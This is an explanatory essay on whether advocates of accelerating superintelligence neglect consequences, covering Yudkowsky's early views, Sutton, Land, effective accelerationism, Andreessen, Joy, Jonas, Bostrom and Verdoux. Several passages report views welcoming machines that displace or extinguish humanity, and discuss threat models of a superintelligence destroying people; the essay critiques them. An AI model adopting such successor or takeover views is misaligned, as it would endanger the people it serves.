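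Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed the argument that had made him so sure, while warning that he did not fully trust his memory of it. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *g* be what people gain by building a superintelligence if it has one. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and building gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore

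*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *g*.

As long as *g* is positive, this is positive too, however small *p* is. So he thought he could ignore the possibility that life is meaningless and act as if it had a meaning, even without knowing what the meaning was.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message to the mailing list, Yudkowsky was still sure that the superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race. He wrote that some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction sooner or later, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" He said that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

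The arithmetic is correct, but it omits the possibility that no meaning binds every possible mind and people's lives still matter because people care about them. Suppose someone gives a probability of 50 per cent to a meaning that every mind would recognise, 30 per cent to nothing mattering at all, and 20 per cent to value that depends on what people care about. She thinks that building the machine is worth +10 in the first case, 0 in the second and −100 in the third, where it kills everyone for nothing. Her expected gain is 5 + 0 − 20, or −15. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that only the case in which nothing matters drops out of the sum. Besides, *g* could be negative even if life has a meaning, since the machine might discover that meaning and not care.

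In 2008, Yudkowsky traced his error to how he had understood the word "should". He had thought of it as a kind of force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do, and had assumed without noticing that this force was what people mean by "right".

He gave up the old view slowly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated it as an open question whether an artificial mind would be benevolent, and described design features meant to make it so. But according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he still regarded this as a precaution, since he was not sure that a superintelligence could spend its power on something worthless. He changed his mind while working on a science-fiction story about a physical device that forces certain outcomes. He compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, and concluded that all three narrow the range of possible futures.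 The mechanism that does this is separate from the measure of which outcomes count as good, so the same mechanism will steer towards different outcomes if it is given a different measure.

He then reconsidered the AI he had proposed in the 1990s, whose programmers would give it no goals and leave it to work out the right ones by logic. In 1998 he had thought that if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would become inert. He now concluded that it would have wiped out the human race and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably it would have kept collecting the means to pursue an ultimate goal while never finding one.

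In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002 and drew a general lesson about acting in ignorance. He had claimed to take the risk of a fundamental mistake into account, and had constructed careful arguments for tolerating it. But a piece of ground can contain a landmine even if the arguments for stepping on it are excellent. He wrote that only refusing to go on until he knew positively that the ground was safe could have saved him. People who followed this rule everywhere would never have tried anything new, but it is more reasonable for a step that cannot be undone.

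Yudkowsky's change of mind does not in itself refute his old argument, and one reader of these posts asked how much such large failures had lowered his confidence in the views he now held. But the objection to the old argument does not depend on his change of mind, since Bostrom had made it in 1998. Some who doubt Yudkowsky's later warnings accept it too. Yudkowsky asked Caplan (2016), an economist, which of a list of claims about dangerous AI he denied, and Caplan agreed with the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice". None of this proves that moral internalism is false, but trust in smarter successors depends on that unsettled philosophical theory, and people would learn whether it was true only after they had handed over control.

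People still welcome machines as humanity's successors, but often for a different reason. An essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation quotes a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. Sutton admitted that intelligent machines could "displace us from existence", but he found this less alarming than many people do because the machines would be our "mind children". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people could regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

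Parents can accept that their children will outlive and outdo them, but they usually spend about twenty years passing something on, such as a language, a sense of humour or a dislike of cruelty. People would also have made Bostrom's bench-building machine, but it would have inherited nothing they cared about. Whether a machine deserves to be called a child therefore depends on what its makers manage to pass on to it, which is another reason to take care and not to rush.

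The British philosopher Nick Land finds the prospect of a future without humans joyous, according to a June 2026 *Aeon* essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), a hostile commentary. Land does not claim that the machines that succeed us will be good by any human standard. On Lê's account, he is committed to knowing reality as it is, however inhuman, and people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Mind Matters reduces the reasoning to the claim that because living things are elaborate machines and death ends everything, the machines that extinguish us will be better than we are. If that is the reasoning, it is a bad argument, because even if people and computers are both machines, that alone is no reason to prefer either.

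### Trust in a process without a destination

Max More and the Extropians held perpetual progress, the endless overcoming of limits on life, intelligence and freedom, as one of their principles, so they set no final goal. They did not ask anyone to trust a particular mind. They thought each generation could choose its next step with more knowledge than its ancestors had, so it would be foolish for the ancestors to choose the whole route. On this view, not knowing where progress ends is no objection to it, just as physicists in 1700 were right to go on doing physics although they could not have described quantum mechanics.

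This is a good reply to anyone who demands a blueprint of the future before allowing the next invention. It works as long as people can correct their mistakes. A physicist who publishes a wrong result can withdraw it, but a species that has built its replacement may not get another turn. More's principle is also about continuing, and says little about speed. A journey without a destination has no arrival to be late for, so anyone who wants to travel faster needs a further reason, for instance that people are dying on the way. (More later wrote a Proactionary Principle about how to weigh the risks of new technology against the costs of restricting it.)

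The Extropians also did not think every outcome was acceptable. Alexander Chislenko, who contributed to the 1998 debate, noticed that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". His remedy was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. He left the destination of that process open, but he still had clear preferences about its direction. He wanted many independent minds trading with one another, with safeguards, and he feared a single fragile mind that absorbed everyone. He called it a duty to build the tools for the future people would like to see.

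Effective accelerationists trust a process much older than human plans. According to the essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, the movement's founders are Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, and a writer known as Bayeslord. Their argument starts from the thermodynamic idea of free energy, which is energy that can still do work, like the energy in petrol before it burns. They hold that when energy flows through matter, as sunlight does on Earth, arrangements that are good at using up free energy become more common over time. They call this process dissipative adaptation and think it produced life and, later, intelligent animals.

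They extend the idea to the economy, describing capitalism as a "meta-organism" that directs individuals towards sustaining and expanding civilisation. They see superhuman AI as an attractor, a state towards which feedback pulls every sufficiently advanced civilisation. In their view, people can either accept this as the purpose of the universe and speed up the creation of their successors, or try to freeze technology and guarantee collapse.

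The essay's writer admits to a philosophical affinity for the movement but rejects this last step, arguing that nobody can derive what people ought to do from what physical systems tend to do. If AIs rearranged all the atoms of the solar system into one intricate crystal, the result would be extraordinarily improbable and so have very low entropy, but he asks what the point would be. Free energy lets someone do useful work, and what counts as useful depends on who is judging, so an accelerationist still needs some idea of what people are accelerating towards.

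Biological processes can also favour things that are not good. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because it works, but nobody concludes that it is admirable. Thermodynamics cannot support one policy over another either, because everything that happens obeys its laws, including a government's ban on AI and a company's work to build it.

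The argument from markets is stronger if it rests on experience. Over the past two centuries, markets and new technology have made many people much richer and healthier, so it is reasonable to expect more of the same. But markets did this partly because the buyers were people. A baker whose bread nobody liked went bankrupt. If machines came to do most of the work and buying, the same competition would reward whatever suited machines, and past experience is little guide to how people would fare then.

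Many people who call themselves e/acc may not want that outcome. Most of them seem to the essay's writer to be optimists who expect AI to be a tool for humanity. In the founders' theory, however, human wants are already subordinate to the growth of the whole. People who share the label may therefore want to go faster for different reasons, some because they expect AI to serve humanity better and others because they expect it to be humanity's successor.

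### "It is coming anyway"

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that a singularity happens to every intelligent species that does not destroy itself first, and that it would happen to humans whether they liked it or not. Land also saw the outcome as inevitable, but described it more dramatically. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay quotes him describing the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

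Sutton gave a more ordinary argument in his 2025 interview. He said that there is no single authority that speaks for humanity and could arrange a halt. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop when machines reach the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that digital minds or augmented humans would inevitably take over from people as they are now.

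Vinge felt the attraction of such arguments but distrusted it. Replying to Yudkowsky in 1998, he said he wanted to agree, but noticed the power of joining "Good Thing" to "Inevitable Tide of Time". He wrote that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. It lets an advocate tell people who doubt the change would be good that it is coming anyway, and tell people who doubt it is coming that they ought to help bring it about, without having to defend either claim for long. Vinge did not think the combination's power refuted the arguments, because sometimes a thing is both good and inevitable. He recommended watching events and comparing them with the scenarios people had imagined.

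Even if the singularity is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry towards it. If it will come at the same time and in the same form whatever people do, working for or against it is pointless. If work can bring it forward, other work can presumably delay it, and "inevitable" must then mean that it will happen eventually unless something else destroys civilisation first. Death is inevitable in this sense, but few people take that as a reason to die sooner, and most care a great deal about when and how they die.

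By Yudkowsky's own account, people could affect both the date of the singularity and their chances of reaching it. In the same comment in which he called the singularity unavoidable, he wrote that "The Singularity is when we make it", and explained that the year 2005 on his T-shirts was a target, not a prediction. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he called his timeline "interventionist" because he wanted to change the future rather than project it. He also believed that some species die out before reaching the singularity.

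Others who thought the change unstoppable also left its form open. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay quotes a 2017 text on the merging of people and machines by Sam Altman, later one of the best-known heads of an AI company. Altman wrote that the merging "probably cannot be stopped" but could go two ways. Humanity could be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or it could work out what a successful merge would look like. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge likewise asked whether such progress could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive.

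The republished essay illustrates this with a phase transition, a sudden change in how the parts of a system are arranged, as when water freezes. When iron cools below about 770 °C, neighbouring atoms line up magnetically, and only reheating the iron will prevent that. But no law fixes the direction in which they line up, and a weak magnet held nearby at the right moment can determine that direction. If society is approaching a transition of this kind, people may be unable to stop it but still able to influence its outcome. Sutton's four claims also allow for such influence, because they concern the long run and don't specify a date or what the successors would want.

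A more practical version of the argument is that somebody else will make the change anyway, so a developer who slows down to work on safety only lets a careless rival win. Yudkowsky used to make this argument himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he suspected that people who make it can easily imagine reading about a competitor's success in the newspapers but find it hard to imagine that their own machine might kill everyone. He argued that a project can be the best available and still not be good enough. The argument about rivals holds only if the developer who hurries has a real chance of a good result and the rival has a smaller one.

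### The danger of standing still

The science-fiction writer David Brin gave an unusual reason in the 1998 debate for believing in a coming singularity. He said the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". In his view, weapons of mass destruction were spreading from nations to groups and individuals, and everyone was doomed unless sanity and wisdom grew rapidly.

This is a poor reason to expect a singularity, because an outcome does not become more likely when the alternative is terrible. It is a much better reason to act, since someone on the third floor of a burning house may be right to jump without seeing where they will land. But Brin wanted wiser people and a society in which everyone could hold everyone else to account, not faster machines. Speeding up all technology would also speed up the development of the weapons he feared.

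Yudkowsky had a more specific fear, which gave him a reason to want the machine built sooner. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he recalled a debate from 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought it would be easy to defend against such machines, and spoke of impregnable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. During this debate he first noticed that humanity might not survive.

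One danger was that such machines might copy themselves. A reader of the 2008 post calculated that if a machine could copy itself in six minutes, ten doublings would turn one machine into about a thousand in an hour, and there would be about a million after two hours and a billion after three. That would leave governments little time to respond. Another reader, Lara Foster, thought this unlikely, because nobody has a reason to build a machine that can feed on anything it touches. She expected a smaller accident that would kill several thousand people and lead to strict regulation. Nick Tarleton was more worried that fast manufacturing would let countries fight conventional and nuclear wars on a scale never possible before.

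In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that people had to create a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a nanotechnological war, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of failure, which he defined as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He did not think people could count on having until 2020, but nobody had developed the weapons for such a war by then.

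A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose that each year without a superintelligence carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills everyone, and that a benevolent superintelligence would end that risk. The chance of surviving ten more years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Suppose also that a superintelligence built now has a 30 per cent chance of being deadly. Building now then gives a 70 per cent chance of survival. Waiting ten years gives 0.90 × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability that the later machine is deadly. Waiting is better only if ten years of work can bring *b* below about 23 per cent.

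The danger of waiting has to be weighed against the danger that the machine itself turns out badly, and against how much extra time would reduce the second danger. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky hardly considered either, because he was sure that a superintelligence would be ethical. He later also found his own reasoning suspicious. Before he worried about nanotechnology, he had wanted to build AI as fast as possible for its benefits. When he discovered that technology could destroy humanity, he kept the same plan and gave a new reason for it.

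Hurrying can also create the danger it is supposed to prevent. In his replies to the 1998 debate, Vinge imagined two countries whose militaries are each trying to build a superhuman mind, both convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, the race comes down to the last few hours, and both sides take enormous risks. Vinge thought nuclear war would probably do little to stop technical progress, but he said this race might be "a real extinction event". He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer.

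In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also wrote that societies, like sharks, must grow or die.

The approval of new medicines shows that delay can do serious harm that is easy to miss. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the longer approval process of the FDA, the American drug regulator, prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by holding up good ones. Newspapers print photographs of children harmed by a bad drug, but they cannot do the same for patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved.

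One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the useless and dangerous drugs that nobody tries to sell because they could never be approved. Another pointed out that the past record cannot reflect technology's growing power to destroy. An unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed a few dozen people, but engineers could study the wreckage and build a better boiler. In the long run, getting railways sooner may have been worth some explosions. Nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone. Andreessen's argument is therefore strong for medicines, crops and most software, where people survive the failures. For a superintelligence, the argument depends on the assumption that the machine would cure the sick, which is in doubt.

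Andreessen and the founders of e/acc also make the alternative look worse than it has to be. They present a choice between growing and dying, or between racing ahead and freezing technology for ever, and few people would choose to stop on those terms. But people could spend five more years testing a superintelligence before switching it on, while others continued to develop vaccines, batteries and better network security.

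## Do advocates of acceleration pay too little attention to consequences?

Critics who accuse advocates of acceleration of neglecting consequences may mean that the advocates ignore the dangers, that they name them but carry on as before, or that they weigh them and still decide to hurry. Similarly, a driver may go through a red light because he didn't see it, because he drove on out of habit, or because his passenger is bleeding to death and he thinks the risk of a collision is worth taking. To find out whether someone has weighed a danger, it helps to ask whether a greater danger would change their recommendation.

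### When people can do more than they can foresee

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the most general form of the accusation before the transhumanist movement existed. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older moral rules dealt with how people treated their neighbours. The harm from a lie or a broken promise usually appeared soon and nearby, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-considered act. A Greek farmer could plough the same hillside all his life without thinking he might damage the Earth.

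Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, add up and often cannot be undone. Each step also changes the conditions for the next one, so experience becomes a poor guide. Jonas thought people therefore have a duty to know what their actions will do, but cannot fully meet it because they learn how to build things before they learn the consequences. He concluded that ignorance of the final effects is "itself a reason for responsible restraint". His new moral rule was to act so that the effects are compatible with the lasting existence of genuine human life. He admitted he could not prove this rule, since someone can want to sacrifice the future for a pleasant present without contradicting himself.

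In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the 1979 book that expanded this essay, Jonas added that when so much is at stake, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. One of his reasons is that a person may bet her own savings but not her neighbour's, and nobody may bet the existence of humanity. Suppose engineers think that a machine has a 99 per cent chance of making everyone rich and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who compares expected gains and losses might build it. Jonas's rule would forbid it, even if the engineers improved the odds.

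Jonas, in *The Heuristics of Fear*, hoped that people would believe his warnings, act on them and so prove them wrong. This makes it hard to judge warnings by what happens afterwards. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his remark that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it is unfair to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. We cannot tell from that outcome whether the warnings had worked or had been exaggerated.

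A more serious weakness is that the rule is useful only if one of the options is safe. If a laboratory technique might help someone create a plague that kills everyone, but might also be the only way to stop a natural one, then both allowing and banning it could lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Brin both thought humanity was already in such a position. The rule works best against people who want a dangerous machine mainly for the wealth and pleasure it would bring.

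Anyone who accepts Vinge's claim that an "opaque wall" hides the future has no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one. A 2017 article in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that if the world after a singularity has nothing in common with ours, we have no data from which to estimate the chances of salvation or extinction, and can "project anything we like" onto it.

### Giving up some kinds of research

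Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. Joy took the prediction seriously, and it frightened him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnological machines share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear bomb also requires rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group.

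Bill Joy did not think that people would have to be wicked or stupid for accelerating technology to turn out badly. The physicists of the Manhattan Project started work because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, a calculation by Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and they went ahead. Joy attributed this to momentum. When he raised the newer dangers, people told him that experts had already written about them. He replied, "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting."

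Joy also reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Taken literally, this allows for a nearly even chance of failure. Few people would accept that risk unless the alternative were worse.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He distrusted technical defenses. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed protecting living things with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy feared that the machines might attack them instead. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that declines to invent them also keeps them from its enemies. Joy also wanted inspections on an unprecedented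 scale, and he wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and report violations.

Max More replied a month later, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought it absurd to expect six billion people to give up technologies that offered them health, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If the responsible countries alone stopped, the technology would end up with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to speed up their research and develop defences as they went.

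The history of biological weapons gives him some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. But More's conclusion depends on how likely a ban is to succeed and how much harm a failed attempt would do. Suppose the risk of extinction is 30 per cent if nobody tries to ban anything, 5 per cent under a worldwide ban that works, and 35 per cent if only the careful countries stop. If *p* is the chance that an attempted ban works, the risk from trying is

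5*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 − 30*p* per cent.

With these invented numbers, people should try if *p* is above one in six. If the chance of success is practically zero, as More estimated, he is right. But if a failed attempt did no harm, even a very small chance would be worth taking.

Kurzweil also rejected broad relinquishment. According to *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009), he worried that only a totalitarian state could enforce it. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among engineers not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. His position was closer to Joy's than their quarrel suggests, since Joy wanted to give up only what was too dangerous and approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A. They disagreed mainly about how much research was too dangerous and how closely to police it.

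More also objected to relinquishment on ethical grounds. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he thought it might still be the wrong choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. The Extropy Institute reply quotes Nietzsche's *Zarathustra*, in which life declares that it would rather perish than stop overcoming itself. More recognized the danger here but openly valued something above safety. He is entitled to make that choice about his own life, but a policy of acceleration would also risk the lives of people who would rather survive.

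### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle turns Jonas's restraint into a rule for regulators. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

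More wrote his Proactionary Principle against such rules. He complained that they ask what might go wrong if people act, but seldom what will go wrong if they don't, as when slow approval holds up a good drug. Among his own rules are these:

- People should be free to innovate unless someone has good evidence for a restriction.
- Decision makers should count the costs of a restriction as fully as the harms of the technology.
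- They should judge technological and natural risks by the same standard.
- They should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.
- They should keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, and review them later.

Most of this is sensible advice about medicines. It is less helpful about a technology that might kill everyone, because nobody can prove such a danger by pointing to earlier cases. The rule about known threats gives this danger the lowest priority, but More also gave priority to irreversible harms, and his principle does not clearly settle what to do about a harm that is both hypothetical and irreversible. The Wingspread version has the opposite problem, since nobody can prove that a new technology is safe either, so under both principles the side that has to provide the evidence loses.

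### Has technology made life better so far?

Many transhumanists think history supports their view, because people have become healthier and richer as technology advanced. Torres attacked this belief from within the movement in a paper written under the pseudonym Verdoux. In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) summarised that paper and acknowledged writing it.

The paper's first argument is that existential risks are multiplying. In 2002 Bostrom listed 23 categories of these risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Verdoux estimated that only one or two of them existed before 1945, chiefly asteroid or comet impact, so the number would grow 12- to 23-fold between 1945 and 2045. Most of the new dangers come from technologies that transhumanists expect to grow exponentially. Verdoux inferred that the gravest dangers grow exponentially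 too, perhaps towards an "existential risk singularity".

The count is weak evidence because four of the 23 categories are catch-all entries for something unforeseen, and a list of dangers grows whenever someone thinks of another. The inference about growth doesn't work either. Britain had about 8,000 road deaths in 1966 and fewer than 2,000 a year in the 2010s, even though there were far more cars on the road. A probability also cannot keep growing exponentially. If an annual risk of 1 per cent doubled every ten years, it would reach 64 per cent after sixty years and could not double again.

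Verdoux also cited estimates of the risk of extinction by people who had studied it. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 per cent over five hundred years, Bostrom thought at least 25 per cent reasonable for the next hundred, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave intelligent life a 50 per cent chance of not surviving the century. Verdoux saw a rising trend in such figures. But at a constant rate, Leslie's estimate is equivalent to 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 7 per cent per century. All three published within a decade of each other, so the spread from 7 to 50 per cent reflects their disagreement rather than a growing danger. Even the lowest figure is alarming, though Verdoux conceded in a note that scholars who are alarmed about extinction may be more likely to write books about it.

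The second argument is that enthusiasts credit technology with solving problems but forget that it caused them. Early supporters of petrol cars argued that they would reduce pollution, because horses left manure in the streets. Kurzweil discussed "blue goo", tiny police machines that would protect people from "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. Verdoux pointed out that if the police machines worked, people would be about as safe as before anyone had invented either. This is a fair correction to many histories of invention, but some of the problems, such as deaths in childbirth, existed long before factories.

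Kurzweil asked who would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives most people led a couple of centuries ago. Verdoux's third argument is that Kurzweil chose the wrong comparison. The anthropologist Mark Cohen, whom Verdoux quotes, argued that health declined after people took up farming, and that European city-dwellers of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and sickest people in history. If so, some recent progress only made up for earlier losses.

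Cohen nevertheless accepted that health improved in the twentieth century, mainly for better-off people in industrial countries. The several thousand bad years before that show that people can keep inventing things while most of them become worse off, so recent gains do not guarantee future ones. The full record does not show, however, that technology is harmful on balance.

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, thought that the movement had inherited a conflict from the Enlightenment (*Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, 2010). Its faith in inevitable progress conflicts with its respect for evidence, including evidence that species die out and civilisations fall. In 1795 Condorcet predicted that human improvement would never reverse, provided that no "general cataclysm" occurred. That proviso matters a great deal, because the likelihood of a cataclysm is what people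 disagree about.

Hughes thought Kurzweil gave too little weight to predictions of disaster. Kurzweil often pointed out that the curves of technological progress had continued smoothly through wars and depressions. This is evidence that wars of that size do not stop progress, but we can't learn anything from it about a war that nobody survives, because no one would be left to record the effect.

The charge of blind faith does not fit all transhumanists. In 2002, More said that he did not think a rapid change to posthumanity was inevitable, and that biological warfare might destroy the human race first. The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration warned that advanced technologies might cause extinction, but gave equal space to the danger that people would miss out on the benefits because of technophobia. The 2009 revision, which Hughes and Bostrom voted for, stated that "not all change is progress"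 and called for heavily funded work to reduce existential risk.

The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* observes that the Declaration admits "serious risks" while endorsing an ambitious programme to transform the species. (The essay dates these words to 1998, but Hughes attributes them to the 2009 revision.) A warning is easy to put in a declaration, so what transhumanists did about the risks is better evidence of how much attention they paid to them.

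### Warnings from inside the movement

Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, makes it hard to claim that transhumanists as a group ignored consequences. In 1998 he was fairly relaxed about superintelligence. Four years later he thought it was a mistake to put the risk of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the greatest dangers came from technologies nobody had built yet. He wanted governments and researchers to prioritise reducing these dangers and to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He also rejected trial and error as a way to deal with such disasters.

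Some of the dangers Bostrom feared would not kill anyone. He sorted them into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is a sudden disaster, while in a crunch people survive but can never become posthuman. Verdoux noticed an unstated assumption in this definition of existential risk, that a posthuman future is desirable. If humanity gave up enhancement for ever and lived contentedly for another million years, this would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's scheme, but Jonas would presumably have been delighted. Two people can therefore study the same dangers with equal care and disagree about whether to keep developing the technology.

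After arguing that progress was an illusion and the future bleak, Verdoux recommended going on too. "Rational capitulationism", as the paper calls this position, accepts that the transhumanist programme makes self-destruction more likely but holds that every alternative would be worse:

- If governments banned a whole field, such as genetic engineering, amateurs would continue in secret, and they would be more dangerous than professionals in laboratories.
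- If people kept developing technology but refused to enhance themselves, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama preferred, they would still face dangerous machines and germs, and would have no better minds to deal with them.
- If everyone returned to hunting and gathering, most of the present population would starve.

Transhumanism was therefore "the safest unsafe passage", and people with enhanced minds might handle the dangers better than we can.

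This argument by elimination is incomplete because it leaves out licensing and a ban on a few especially dangerous experiments while the rest of a field continues. Verdoux mentioned differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but thought that the world would become more dangerous even with it. That does not make this approach worse than the transhumanist programme, which could include it. The point about amateurs is also stronger for gene editing than for the largest AI systems, which need data centres that are hard to hide. Enhanced minds could be better at making weapons as well as at preventing their use. Verdoux quotes the philosopher Mark Walker's hope that posthumans would be the "brightest and most virtuous" of us, but a treatment that raises intelligence would not necessarily improve character.

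Hughes largely agreed with the paper but complained that its conclusion was not the sort of thing that "stirs men's souls". He may be right, but a recommendation with its dangers spelled out is at least easier to check than a stirring one.

### Harm to people alive now

Torres, who now writes as Émile Torres, later became one of the movement's best-known opponents. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argued that the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, grew out of a group of related ideologies. These include transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that discriminatory attitudes had survived in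 them, and that companies used talk of safety and benefiting humanity to escape responsibility for harming marginalised groups and concentrating power.

This accusation is different from Jonas's. Bostrom can answer Jonas by pointing to his list of catastrophes, but the list does not help a woman whom a biased program has turned down for a job. Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers cannot test a system meant to do everything the way they test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. Engineers know what the X-ray program is for and what counts as a mistake, but nobody can say in advance what all the uses of the general system will be. Gebru and Torres therefore wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

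The engineering point is the stronger of the two and holds regardless of one's view of eugenics. The historical link is real, since Julian Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, but a belief with disreputable origins can still be true. The family includes both people who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people who want to hurry it, so membership is weak evidence of how much attention someone pays to consequences.

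In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, argued that the immortality, superintelligence and space colonies promised by technology billionaires are mostly implausible. He also argued that these promises help to justify the billionaires' wealth and power and draw attention away from present problems. If he is right, accelerationists make a bigger mistake in accepting real harms for benefits that will never arrive than in underestimating the dangers.

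Becker's criticism is hard to combine with Joy's. Joy feared that Kurzweil's predictions might come true, whereas Becker thinks they are largely fantasy. A critic can argue that the technology will do great damage without delivering paradise, but cannot consistently blame advocates both for building an all-powerful machine and for believing that such a machine is possible.

### The charge, writer by writer

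| Writer | Dangers named | Recommendation | Did it follow from the dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993–98 | Human extinction, uncontrollable machines, a military race | Influence the starting conditions and hope for a slow transition | Yes, though he was unsure what would help |
| Yudkowsky, 1996–99 | Nanotechnological war, and later the machine itself | Build superintelligence as soon as possible | Only if it would be ethical, which he assumed |
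| More, in the Extropy Institute reply | Hostile use, accidents, runaway AI | Speed up in open societies and build defences | Only if defence can keep up with attack |
| Kurzweil, 2000–05 | Grey goo, misuse, a large chance that humanity fails | Continue, with defences and fine-grained relinquishment | Partly, since his own odds call for more caution |
| Bostrom, 2002 | 23 categories of existential risk | Put reducing these risks first | Yes, if never becoming posthuman is also a catastrophe |
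| Verdoux | Rapidly growing existential risk | Pursue enhancement anyway | Only if the list of alternatives is complete |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Deaths caused by delay | Do not slow AI down | Not without a reason to dismiss the dangers of speed |

Andreessen comes closest to ignoring the dangers. His manifesto includes "existential risk" in a list of ideas that he blames for demoralising society. He had given his reason a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it will not want to kill anyone. But a machine can steer towards a result without being alive or wanting anything in the way that people do, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov, and the result may harm people.

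The young Yudkowsky is the clearest case of someone who named a danger without letting it affect his plans. By his own account, his dedication hardly depended on how likely disaster was. Kurzweil is harder to classify because he proposed safeguards, but he also thinks humanity's chances are only somewhat better than even, and someone who believes that might be expected to ask for much more time.

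More, Bostrom and Verdoux weighed the dangers and reached conclusions that their critics reject. Those conclusions can change if the facts or values behind them change. Torres called this endorsement of transhumanism "tentative" in 2009 and had abandoned it by 2024.

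## What limits are there in principle on foreseeing the effects of technology?

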